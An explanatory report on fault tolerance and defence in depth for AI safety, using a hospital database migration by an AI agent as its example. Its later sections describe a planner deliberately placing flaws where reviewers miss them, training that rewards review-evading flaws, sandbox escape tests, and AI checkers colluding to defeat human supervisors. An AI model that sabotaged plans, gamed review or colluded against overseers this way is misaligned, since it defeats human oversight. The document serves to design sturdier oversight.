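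The Swiss cheese model is a poor basis for calculation because it gives no way to tell whether two holes have the same cause. Its defenders can reply that Reason described the holes as constantly opening, closing and moving, and that he meant the picture to shift attention from the person who made the last mistake to the organisation's defences, which it does well.

### Layers around AI models

AI developers have recently started to describe their safety measures as layers. In 2024, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby found no mention of diverse safeguards or defence in depth in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined. The frameworks mostly relied on testing the model and then adjusting it, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. By November 2025, developers had adopted defence in depth and were combining safeguards in training, deployment and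 later monitoring, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends defence in depth beyond AI developers. Because technical safeguards may fail, it includes a further layer of measures that make society more resilient, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks. It also notes that there is little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work against harm from AI.

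In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to continue only if they have structured safety documentation. Ideally, each run would have a safety case, an evidence-based argument about its risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed safeguards as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to keep the model from attempting harmful actions, containment limits what it can reach, and monitoring should alert a person and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. These correspond roughly to the IAEA's first three levels.

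Containment layers at AI laboratories failed in 2026, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that sandboxing, which confines a model to a restricted computing environment, should not be the only protection. OpenAI now has its strongest models regularly try to break out of their environments. These attempts test for hidden failures, but λT/2 is a poor guide to how often to run them, because an unchanged sandbox can become inadequate when the next model is better at finding its weaknesses. Each new model therefore needs its own test, even if the previous one recently failed to escape.

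Dung and Mai doubt that the layers are independent. In their example, ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

They then examined seven ways of making AI models safe and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of the methods fit easily into the way developers already train models. These are learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

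- Capabilities grow very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

The last condition threatens six of the seven methods. In a fault tree, a condition certain to defeat every layer would be a minimal cut set of order one, no matter how many layers there were.

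Other pairs of methods, such as debate and representation engineering, share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. But debate is largely untried in highly capable general models, and nobody yet knows whether the two methods would work well together.

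This analysis is a reasoned guess, as Dung and Mai stress. They chose the methods and conditions and didn't measure how often anything fails. A failure condition in their sense means only a non-negligible chance of failure, so two methods can share one and still fail at different times. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its table treats iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both.

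The analysis also covers only methods for building safer models. It leaves out monitoring and other controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers because they work differently. A restriction on network access, for instance, doesn't depend on whether training generalised well. It is therefore reasonable to expect the failures of training and containment to be more independent than the failures of two kinds of training. Still, a much more capable model might be harder both to train safely and to contain.

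A safeguard that fails independently of the existing one can add more protection than a more reliable safeguard that doesn't. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, and a developer can add one of two others. The first fails 2% of the time, but only when the existing safeguard also fails. The second fails 10% of the time, independently. Both safeguards would fail together in 2% of cases with the first and 1% with the second, so the second is the better choice, although a developer who compared their separate test results would choose the first.

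Layers that depend on the same access can fail together. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and correct faults for all users. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy without the filters or monitoring and can retrain it to remove its refusals. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the company can't recall the weights. Publishing them therefore removes or weakens several layers at once, much as the administrator account did in the hospital.

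*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the effects of actions, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. All three are worth checking in the hospital too. A monitor that reads only the migration agent's own log shares its observations, and a monitor that is a copy of the agent shares its misunderstandings. If the agent can switch the monitor off, the monitor's authority isn't independent either. A monitor that reads the database directly, runs different software and belongs to an account the agent can't control would avoid all three problems.

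## How much tolerance gains and what it costs

Fallbacks, duplicates and undo differ greatly in how many missed flaws they help a plan survive. To compare them, suppose the hospital's migration has 1,000 small steps, each with a 0.5% chance of a missed flaw (q = 0.005). If every step has to be right, the migration succeeds only 0.7% of the time.

### Six structures compared

Suppose the planner writes a plan that survives any one flaw, wherever it occurs. The plan works if it contains no missed flaw or exactly one, so for n steps its chance of success is

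(1 − q)^n + nq(1 − q)^(n−1)

A 1,000-step plan that can survive any one missed flaw succeeds only 4% of the time, because it has five missed flaws on average. It would have to survive any eight flaws to succeed more than 90% of the time.

The planner could instead divide the plan into 100 blocks of ten steps, and build each block so that it survives one flaw. A block then fails only if it contains at least two, which has a probability of about 0.0011. All 100 blocks work with probability

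[(1 − q)^10 + 10q(1 − q)^9]^100

or 90%. This plan can survive as many as 100 flaws if they fall in different blocks, although two in the same block ruin it.

If every step has an independent alternative, the plan succeeds with probability (1 − q²)^n, or 97.5%. The probability drops to 59% if a tenth of the flaws also affect the alternative (β = 0.1). A plan with no alternatives succeeds 61% of the time if 90% of missed flaws are undone in time (r = 0.9).

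The last two columns of the table show how long a plan can be before its chance of success drops below 50% or 99%.

| Structure | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest plan at 50% | Longest plan at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps | 2 steps |
| One flaw anywhere | 91% | 4% | 335 | 30 |
| One flaw in each block of ten | 99% | 90% | 6,320 | 90 |
| Independent alternative for every step | 99.8% | 97.5% | 27,725 | 402 |
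| Alternative for every step, β = 0.1 | 95% | 59% | 1,331 | 19 |
| 90% of missed flaws undone in time | 95% | 61% | 1,385 | 20 |

If a plan can survive one flaw in any step, it can be 2.4 times as long with the same 50% chance of success, or 15 times as long with the same 99% chance. The gain is larger at 99% because the plan has to be short enough that one flaw is unlikely, which makes two much less likely still, whereas in a long plan a second flaw soon follows the first. For short plans that have to be very reliable, tolerating one flaw works better than imperfect duplicates or imperfect undo.

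The structures also differ in how much they gain from better review. Without tolerance, the feasible length is roughly proportional to 1/q, so halving q doubles it. An allowance of one flaw for the whole plan doesn't change this. But if every step has an independent alternative, failure per step is q², so the feasible length is proportional to 1/q² and halving q quadruples it. Blocks behave the same way. A block of b steps contains b(b − 1)/2 pairs that could both have flaws, which gives a failure rate per step of about

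(b − 1)q²/2

Smaller blocks are therefore safer, but the planner has to provide for recovery in more places.

### Where the gains stop and when they multiply

Shared flaws limit the gain from a duplicate to a factor of 1/β, and imperfect undo limits the gain to a factor of 1/(1 − r). Both limits are 10 in the table. Near either limit, the feasible length is again proportional to 1/q.

Tolerance within blocks similarly fails when one misunderstanding causes several flaws in the same block. Suppose each block has a 0.005 probability of a misunderstanding that spoils all ten of its steps, and there are no other flaws. The 1,000-step plan then succeeds 61% of the time whether or not each block can survive a single flaw. The planner would do better to group steps that have little in common, so that one misunderstanding puts at most one flaw in each group.

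The gains from two structures multiply when the second works as well on the flaws that get past the first as it does on flaws in general. With β = 0.1, duplicating a step makes failure 9.6 times less likely. If staff then undo 90% of the remaining flaws, failure becomes 96 times less likely, and the 1,000-step plan succeeds 95% of the time.

That may be too hopeful, because most flaws that get past a duplicate are shared. If both exports omit the allergies, they agree, and the agreement may reassure staff who would otherwise have looked further. If staff undo only half of the shared flaws, the combined gain falls to about 20, and the plan succeeds 78% of the time.

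### New parts bring new flaws

Like a voter, a program that merges two versions of a step can itself fail, for example by attaching one patient's allergies to another. Let G be the factor by which a safeguard reduces failure, and c the probability that the added parts spoil the step. The safeguard is worth having only if

q/G + c < q, or c < q(1 − 1/G)

For a duplicate with β = 0.1, c has to be below 0.0045 to break even, so the merging program could be almost as unreliable as the step itself and still leave the plan no worse off than without the duplicate. To keep most of the gain, c has to be well below q/G. If every step has an independent alternative and the merging program fails once in 2,000 steps (c = 0.0005), the 1,000-step plan succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 97.5% if merging never fails. That failure rate lowers the plan's success rate as much as a β of 0.1 would.

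Comparing results less often can reduce this overhead. If a plan compares results once after ten steps instead of after every step, each comparison can be about ten times as likely to fail for the same total risk.

Alternatives also take up reviewers' time. If the hospital writes every step twice without hiring more reviewers, each version gets half as much attention. Suppose this doubles the miss rate, so that q for each version rises to 0.01. A duplicate then helps only if β is below about one half. With β = 0.1, failure is still 4.6 times less likely than with a single, more carefully reviewed version.

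### False alarms

A check can also stop a sound plan. If each check independently raises a false alarm with probability a, a sound plan with n checks runs without interruption with probability (1 − a)^n. At a = 0.005, a sound 1,000-step plan with one check per step has a 0.7% chance of running without interruption, and it averages five false alarms. Five interruptions may not matter if staff can resolve each one in ten minutes, but they could ruin a migration that has to finish overnight.

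False alarms also make people less likely to believe true ones. If a check catches a share d of flaws, the share of its alarms that are true is

dq / (dq + a(1 − q))

With d = 90%, a = 1% and q = 0.005, 31% of alarms are true. If a better planner reduces q to 0.0005, this share drops to 4%, although the check is no worse than before. Staff who have dismissed 24 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the true one too.

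In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes how the South Wales police used face recognition at 15 public events. It helped them find 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91% of all alarms. Dietterich thinks that careful procedures, such as a human check of every alarm, could make such a system reliable, but he doubts that an officer with a body camera could handle the alarms safely while confronting someone who might be armed. Similarly, a planner shouldn't add a check to a step unless someone will have time to examine its alarms.

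### Flaws that stay in the plan

When the 1,000-step plan with blocks of ten succeeds, it still contains at least one missed flaw 99% of the time. Each block with a flaw has lost its protection, but nobody can tell that from the result.

Repairing tolerated flaws matters if the hospital uses the plan again. Suppose a hospital group carries out ten migrations and revises the plan before each one. Every step has two versions, and each revision gives each version a new 0.5% chance of a missed flaw. If staff find and repair all the tolerated flaws after every migration, all ten migrations succeed 78% of the time. If nobody repairs them, all ten succeed 9% of the time. The probability that both versions of a step have a flaw grows roughly with the square of the number of revisions, so staff get little warning from the first few migrations.

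The remedy is to report every disagreement, even when a vote or a fallback has already resolved it. If one of the hospital's three exports omits allergies, a majority vote might still produce a correct database, but someone should repair that export before the next migration.

### When people rely on one another

The calculations so far assume that people work equally carefully whether or not someone else checks the same thing. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. A larger force is more likely to include someone who would help attackers. Guards might also leave the work to their colleagues, which Sagan calls social shirking. An organisation that feels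 well protected might take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. One guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. If the force fails only when all its guards fail, two guards are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective, and six are 0% effective.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If each additional guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15%, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5%, the force's effectiveness soon approaches 100%. Guards might even become more effective in a larger force, because they would be more willing to fight if they expected to win. Bunn accepted that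 the problem was real but noted that no public data showed its size. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a general security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't supply the missing data.

Experiments with people who check machines resemble plan review more closely. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people supervise an automated aid better than one. According to Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, 48 students worked alone and 96 in pairs on a simple flight simulation. An aid told them when to respond to instruments and map positions, but it failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. The participants knew that their instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

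On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person did not significantly change either figure. But the second person also had to solve arithmetic problems, so the study did not test two people giving the task their full attention.

In another experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who expected only their team's performance to be assessed found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and teams did better than individuals.

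Adding a second reviewer whose misses are independent helps unless both reviewers become considerably less careful. If one careful reviewer working alone misses a share m of flaws, a pair does better as long as each misses less than √m, which is 32% when m is 10%. So when pairs do no better than individuals, either they have become much less careful or they tend to miss the same things.

People may also search less attentively after a machine has checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds and missed five in the fourth. People who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while people who followed the robot found 3.3, so the second group missed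 about twice as many. Both groups uncovered about as much of the boards, so the second group seems to have looked less attentively. A person who reviews a plan after an AI reviewer has approved it may also pay less attention.

Hiding the first result may reduce this effect. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with simulated X-ray images containing rare targets. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked, and both inspectors searched as thoroughly as people working alone. Pairs found 71% of targets, close to the 73% or so expected if each inspector missed targets independently at their own rate, while individuals found 40%. Pairs also raised almost twice as many false alarms as individuals. In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see the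 first marks and spent less time searching, but pairs still found more targets than individuals.

### Double checks of medication

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient, so that one can catch the other's errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with single-checking. In a simulation trial by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, two nurses caught more errors than one but still missed many.

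The most informative trial so far is *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), in which 41 pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals gave simulated medication containing planted errors. Each pair tried single and double checking in random order. In the double checks, each nurse separately confirmed details such as the drug and the dose.

| Nurses | Errors caught by single checks | Errors caught by double checks |
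|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% |
| More experienced | 63% | 83% |

If the two nurses' misses had been independent, the second nurse would have caught two-thirds of the errors the first missed, and double-checking would have caught 89% of all errors. The actual result was equivalent to the second nurse catching only a third of the errors the first missed. Only the experienced nurses improved significantly with double-checking. The less experienced ones caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers, which suggests they relied on the second. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medication.

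In ordinary hospital work the benefit may be smaller, because nurses often skip the second check or don't perform it independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that common reasons were interruptions, a heavy workload and having no colleague available. A second reviewer's signature therefore doesn't prove that a second review took place.

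The instructions for the second check can greatly affect how many errors it catches. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 2010 simulation in which the second nurse used a checklist to catch medication meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist, and 80% when it told them to verify the patient's identity. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, displaying the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions had no effect. A specific question, such as "Which tables are in the old database but not in the export?", may help a reviewer more than a general request to be careful.

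### The high-reliability reply

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how some organisations run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Their work offers a reply to Sagan because it suggests that an organisation can keep people from relying too much on one another.

In an article for AIhub, Dietterich summarises the practices that Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld identified in these organisations. Staff report every mistake and study near misses. They treat a lack of near misses as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They seek out people with different expertise and hold frequent adversarial reviews, and anyone who sees a problem can halt operations. Several of these practices directly address the drawbacks of tolerance. For example, reporting near misses reveals tolerated flaws before a second flaw combines with them.

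This research mostly covers organisations with good records, so it can't show how many others followed the same practices and had accidents anyway, or how much each practice helps. But the experiments with individual feedback support the general idea that pairs can work well if each person remains responsible for the result.

According to Cymek, baggage screening software inserts images of fake threats among the real images, because people become worse at finding things that rarely appear. A hospital could likewise plant known flaws in some of the plans it gives its reviewers, and remove them afterwards. This would keep reviewers alert and measure how many flaws each of them misses.

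### The price of robustness

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a way to choose how much tolerance to build into the solution of an optimisation problem with uncertain numbers. Earlier methods could protect a solution against every number taking its worst value at once, which was safe but made the solution much worse on the measure being optimised. Bertsimas and Sim let the user set a limit, Γ, on how many numbers may take their worst values, and the solution must work whichever numbers those are. The price of robustness is how much worse this solution is than the best one that ignores uncertainty.

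Suppose the hospital loads its records in ten batches. Each normally takes 20 minutes but has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of taking 30. The wards have to work on paper during the load, so the hospital wants to reserve as little time as possible. Its choices are as follows.

| Overruns allowed for (Γ) | Time reserved | Price | Chance of running out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 minutes | none | 65% |
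| 1 | 210 | 5% | 26% |
| 2 | 220 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 230 | 15% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 300 | 50% | 0 |

The first ten extra minutes reduce the risk by 39 percentage points, and the third ten reduce it by less than six. Allowing for all ten overruns takes more than three times as much extra time as allowing for three, but removes only the remaining 1.3% risk.

The number of failures that a k-fault-tolerant plan can survive works much like Γ, but the added burden can grow more steeply as that number rises. For the robot with spare tyres, surviving one flat took one extra action and raised its chance of arriving by 16 percentage points. Surviving a second flat took three more actions and added only 2.4 points.

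The guarantee for up to Γ overruns doesn't depend on how likely overruns are, but the last column of the table does. If a slow network delays all ten batches together, a plan that allows for three overruns does no better than one that allows for none.

### The value of waiting

The hospital also has to decide how long to wait before taking an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined this problem in a 1974 paper about whether to develop a natural area. If people may learn more about the area's value later, developing it now has a disadvantage that is easy to overlook, because it prevents them from using what they learn. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open its quasi-option value. It is the expected value of waiting and acting on new information, minus the expected value of waiting and ignoring it.

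Suppose there is a 1% chance that the hospital's new database is incomplete (p), and that losing the missing records would cost $1 million (L). Keeping the old database costs $2,000 a month. If something is missing, there is a 90% chance that staff will notice within the first month (r) and can copy it across at little expense. If the hospital would otherwise delete the old database anyway, the quasi-option value of waiting a month is

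p · r · L = 0.01 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $9,000

This is more than the $2,000 it costs to wait, so the hospital should keep the old database for a month.

If nobody finds anything missing, the chance that the new database is incomplete falls to about 0.1%. Even if staff would be just as likely to find a gap in the second month, waiting is now worth only about $900, so the hospital should delete the old database. But if staff are unlikely to open some patients' files in the first month, r is lower and the risk remaining after that month is higher, which can justify a longer delay.

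Waiting has quasi-option value only if it can change the decision. If nobody looks at the new database during the month, r is zero and the hospital gains nothing from the $2,000 it spent.

### Better review or duplicate steps

A planner with limited resources may have to choose between improving review and adding tolerance. Suppose a 100-step plan has the usual average q of 0.005, with f = 5% and m = 10%. The hospital can either halve the share of flaws that review misses at every step or duplicate the ten riskiest steps with β = 0.1. The better choice depends on how unevenly risk is distributed across the steps.

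| Share of missed flaws in the riskiest ten steps | Neither | Halve misses everywhere | Duplicate the ten | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 78% | 63% | 80% |
| 30% | 61% | 78% | 69% | 83% |
| 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 93% |

Duplication is better if the ten steps account for more than about 57% of missed flaws. That is plausible if plans resemble the fault trees Stamatelatos and colleagues described, in which a small fraction of events usually caused most of the risk.

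Halving the misses may also be harder than it sounds. In the nurses' trial, a second check reduced missed errors by only a third. If the same is true here and the ten riskiest steps account for 80% of missed flaws, a second review of all 100 steps raises the plan's chance of success to 72%. At ten minutes per review, that takes about 17 hours. Reviewing only the ten riskiest steps a second time takes less than two hours and raises the chance to 69%. If a duplicate takes an hour to write, review and compare, duplicating those ten steps takes ten hours and raises the chance to 86%.

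Duplication also helps with errors that reading the plan can't reveal, but it loses its advantage if the two versions share too many flaws. In the 80% case, halving the misses everywhere works better than duplication once β exceeds about 0.36. The coding-agent experiment by Ron and colleagues corresponded to a β of about one third, so in practice the two options could perform about equally well.

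The hospital also has to know which ten steps are the riskiest. If it correctly identifies only five and duplicates five ordinary steps in place of the others, the plan succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 78% from halving the misses at every step. Better review of every step is therefore the safer choice when nobody is very confident about where the flaws are likely to be.

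## When the planner chooses where the flaws are

The calculations so far treat missed flaws as accidents. The hospital's table list was wrong by mistake, and nothing made that mistake more likely to coincide with a failed backup. But a planner might want the migration to fail, or its training might have rewarded plans that reviewers approve, which favours flaws that reviewers don't notice. In both cases, the locations of the remaining flaws are no longer random.

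### Two flaws in one pair

Suppose a plan has 50 tasks with two versions of each, making 100 steps in 50 pairs. A task fails only if both versions carry a missed flaw. If the plan contains two missed flaws in random places, the second has a 1 in 99 chance of landing in the same pair as the first, so about 1% of such plans fail. A planner trying to make the plan fail puts both flaws in one pair, and the plan fails every time.

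In a fault tree, each pair is a minimal cut set of order two. For accidental flaws, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the cut sets. A deliberate planner needs only one, and because it supplies the flaws itself, f is 1 for every step in it. If it plants flaws in one cut set and reviewers miss each flaw independently, then

P(harm by accident) ≈ sum over all cut sets of the product of f · m

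P(harm by design) = the largest product of m in any one cut set

With f = 5% and m = 10%, accidental flaws ruin 22% of plans that have one version of each task and 0.125% of plans that have two, so the second version makes failure about 180 times less likely. But a planner gets one planted flaw past review 10% of the time and two past it 1% of the time, so the second version makes this kind of failure only ten times less likely, a factor of 1/m. If reviewers miss a type of flaw half the time, the factor is two.

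Reviewers who find two flaws in one pair have some evidence that the planner placed them deliberately, since random placement would produce this only 1 time in 99. However, an honest planner that misunderstood the task could easily make the same mistake in both versions.

### Flaws that survive training

A planner can come to favour hidden flaws without intending to. Suppose five-sixths of its flaws are obvious ones that reviewers miss 2% of the time, and the rest are subtle ones that reviewers miss half the time. Reviewers then miss 10% of flaws on average, so q is still 0.005. Training then rewards the planner for plans that reviewers approve. It stops making obvious mistakes but makes as many subtle ones as before.

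Reviewers now find 91% fewer flaws, but q has fallen by only 17%, to 0.0042. Reviewers might wrongly conclude that the plans are about ten times better. If training also rewards shortcuts whose flaws are subtle, q can rise even as reviewers find fewer flaws.

The same can happen when another AI system does the reviewing. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI rated the risk that an AI system would exploit a helper system used to align it. The risk was rated high for learning from human feedback and for debate between AI systems, and low to medium for imitation learning and auditing tools. These ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than on measurements.

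### How many flaws a planner has to place

Structures that work well against accidental flaws may work less well against a planner that places flaws deliberately. The table compares plans of 1,000 steps with q = 0.005. The last column assumes the planner uses flaws that each reviewer independently misses half the time.

| Structure | Success if flaws are accidental | Flaws the planner has to place | Chance that all pass review |
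|---|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | 0.7% | 1 | 50% |
| One flaw anywhere | 4% | 2 | 25% |
| One flaw in each block of ten | 90% | 2 | 25% |
| Two versions of every step | 97.5% | 2 | 25% |
| Three versions of every step | 99.99% | 3 | 13% |
| Any eight flaws anywhere | 93% | 9 | 0.2% |

Blocks and second versions work well against accidental flaws because those usually fall in different places. Against a deliberate planner, they are no better than a plan that survives one flaw in total. A plan that survives any eight flaws does slightly worse than two versions of every step when flaws are accidental, but a deliberate planner has to get nine flaws past review to make it fail.

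A k-fault-tolerant plan withstands up to k faults wherever they occur, even if the planner chose their locations. It is not guaranteed to withstand k + 1. The guarantee covers only the failures in the plan's model, so a planner that wrote the model has decided what counts as a failure. Plans that tolerate many faults are also hard to find.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound of a · b, for a second channel that may be perfect, also rises to b if the planner can make the first channel fail whenever it likes, because a becomes 1. In the hospital, the limit on wrong deletions rises from 0.05% to 10%, the chance that the comparison program has any fault. The program is still worth having, because a perfect program blocks every wrong deletion, whatever the planner intends. But the argument that wrong deletions are rare now depends entirely on the evidence that b is small.

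Verification before irreversible steps can likewise work for any planner, but only if the measurements are sound. Suppose a deletion has five preconditions, one of which is false. If 2% of readings are wrong at random, the deletion goes ahead about 2% of the time. If the planner can influence the reading of the false precondition, the deletion always goes ahead.

### Generals who may be traitors

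A vote can also go wrong if a dishonest participant tells different voters different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. Their method has to guarantee two things:

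- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Three generals can't achieve this if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to obey an order to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and sends them different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

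Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others has still heard the correct order twice. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have heard the same three orders and make the same decision.

Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. If 3m generals were enough, three generals could each play the parts of m of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

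Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. A commander who sends two different orders has signed both, so the loyal lieutenants can see that he is a traitor. The kind of signature needed depends on the cause of the fault. Lamport and colleagues note that a simple calculation with a secret number protects against a malfunctioning computer, which could produce a valid signature only by luck. Protection against a "malicious intelligence" requires cryptography.

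Reaching agreement can also take many messages. With n generals, m of them traitors, messages may have to pass through m + 1 stages, and their number can reach (n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − m − 1). That is 120 messages for seven generals with two traitors, and 3,024 for ten with three.

The guarantee holds whatever the traitors do, but it ensures only that the participants agree, not that they are right. Lamport and colleagues point out that if an input device supplies meaningless values, their method can only ensure that every computer uses the same ones. If the migration agent tells all the hospital's checkers that the new database is complete when it isn't, they will all agree on that false report.

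The guarantee also requires a limit on the number of traitors. We can't assume that at most one of four copies of the same AI model is a traitor, because whatever makes one copy dishonest probably affects the others.

A few dishonest checkers can decide a close vote. If three of five honest checkers reject a plan and two approve it, two dishonest checkers can get it approved by four votes to three. Lamport and colleagues accept this because neither decision can be called bad when loyal generals are almost evenly divided. That seems too lenient for plan review, where a subtle flaw may be what divides the honest checkers.

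### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

If people can't check a plan themselves, they might have AI systems check one another, but the systems could collude against them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler restates an argument from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can make such collusion a losing strategy. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

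| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The rest can still succeed | The attempt fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Diverse or opposed |
| Communication | Free | A few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single, with little visible to others |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

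Drexler argues that good engineering tends to create the conditions in the last column anyway. For example, several competing proposals lead to better answers, and varied critics find more mistakes.

The first two conditions depend on each other. A critic of Drexler's argument pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a larger circle makes it easier to gather enough people for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Who is right depends on how many accomplices the plotters need. Suppose each of ten systems would collude with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. All ten would collude about six times in a million, but at least three would do so 62% of the time. Adding checkers therefore helps only if one or very few objections can stop the plan, and that rule causes more false alarms.

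### The cookie game

*On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, examines how opposed systems could come to cooperate. In his example, two agents each get a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief one point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses two points and the other agent gains one. Each agent seems better off stopping the other, so no cookies should disappear.

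But both gain if each promises to stop the other only if the other stops it. Even without promises, they can cooperate because they meet every day. If neither ever stops the other, each earns one point a day. An agent that stops the other earns two points that day, but earns nothing afterwards if this ends their cooperation for good. In that case, each agent does at least as well by cooperating if it values tomorrow's points at least half as much as today's.

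Letting the agents meet only once removes this incentive, but they might still coordinate by communicating, reading each other's reasoning or simulating each other. Christiano therefore describes a cautious design rule of assuming that a system with parts optimised for different aims will end up pursuing some combination of those aims.

He wasn't convinced that collusion was inevitable, though, because common training methods reward each action rather than its distant consequences. If training minimises a loss ℓ over a series of inputs Bᵢ, and the problem is mathematically well behaved (convex), then for any fixed alternative f′,

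Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + a term that grows more slowly than the number of rounds

So if a checker could score better by stopping thefts on the inputs it receives, training would push it to do so, even if that left it worse off later. This supports training checkers on single judgements. It is much less reassuring about agents rewarded for the outcome of a whole task. Another limitation is that neural network training is not convex.

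### Objections from Drexler's critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Drexler that it takes some hubris to expect twenty systems much smarter than people to work against each other when they would all gain by cooperating. He argued that the systems could predict one another's reasoning, which people couldn't do. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. He claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him.

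Another critic found this standard unhelpful because researchers have to choose between approaches by how likely they are to work. The critic is right in the case of a hospital that has to approve a plan. The hospital needs evidence about its own checkers, and knowing that some other arrangement would work doesn't help.

Opposed aims may also protect less than they appear to. Suppose two AI systems want different things, and each values winning control at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they defeated their human supervisors together and then tossed a coin for control, each would have an expected value of ½. If the supervisors shut both down, each would get 0, so they would rather cooperate. Only systems with exactly opposite aims, for which the other's victory counts as −1, would be indifferent. A reply in the same discussion suggested that systems partly aligned with people might side with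 people, but that assumes alignment has already had some success.

Copies of one model pose a particular problem because they may have no reason to betray one another. Drexler would treat them as a single source of information when it matters. He would also restrict their communication, deny them a shared clock, and rerun saved copies with different questions to expose inconsistent answers. Critics doubted that designers could restrict communication between models on the internet, or keep models trained on much of the world's text from sharing knowledge.

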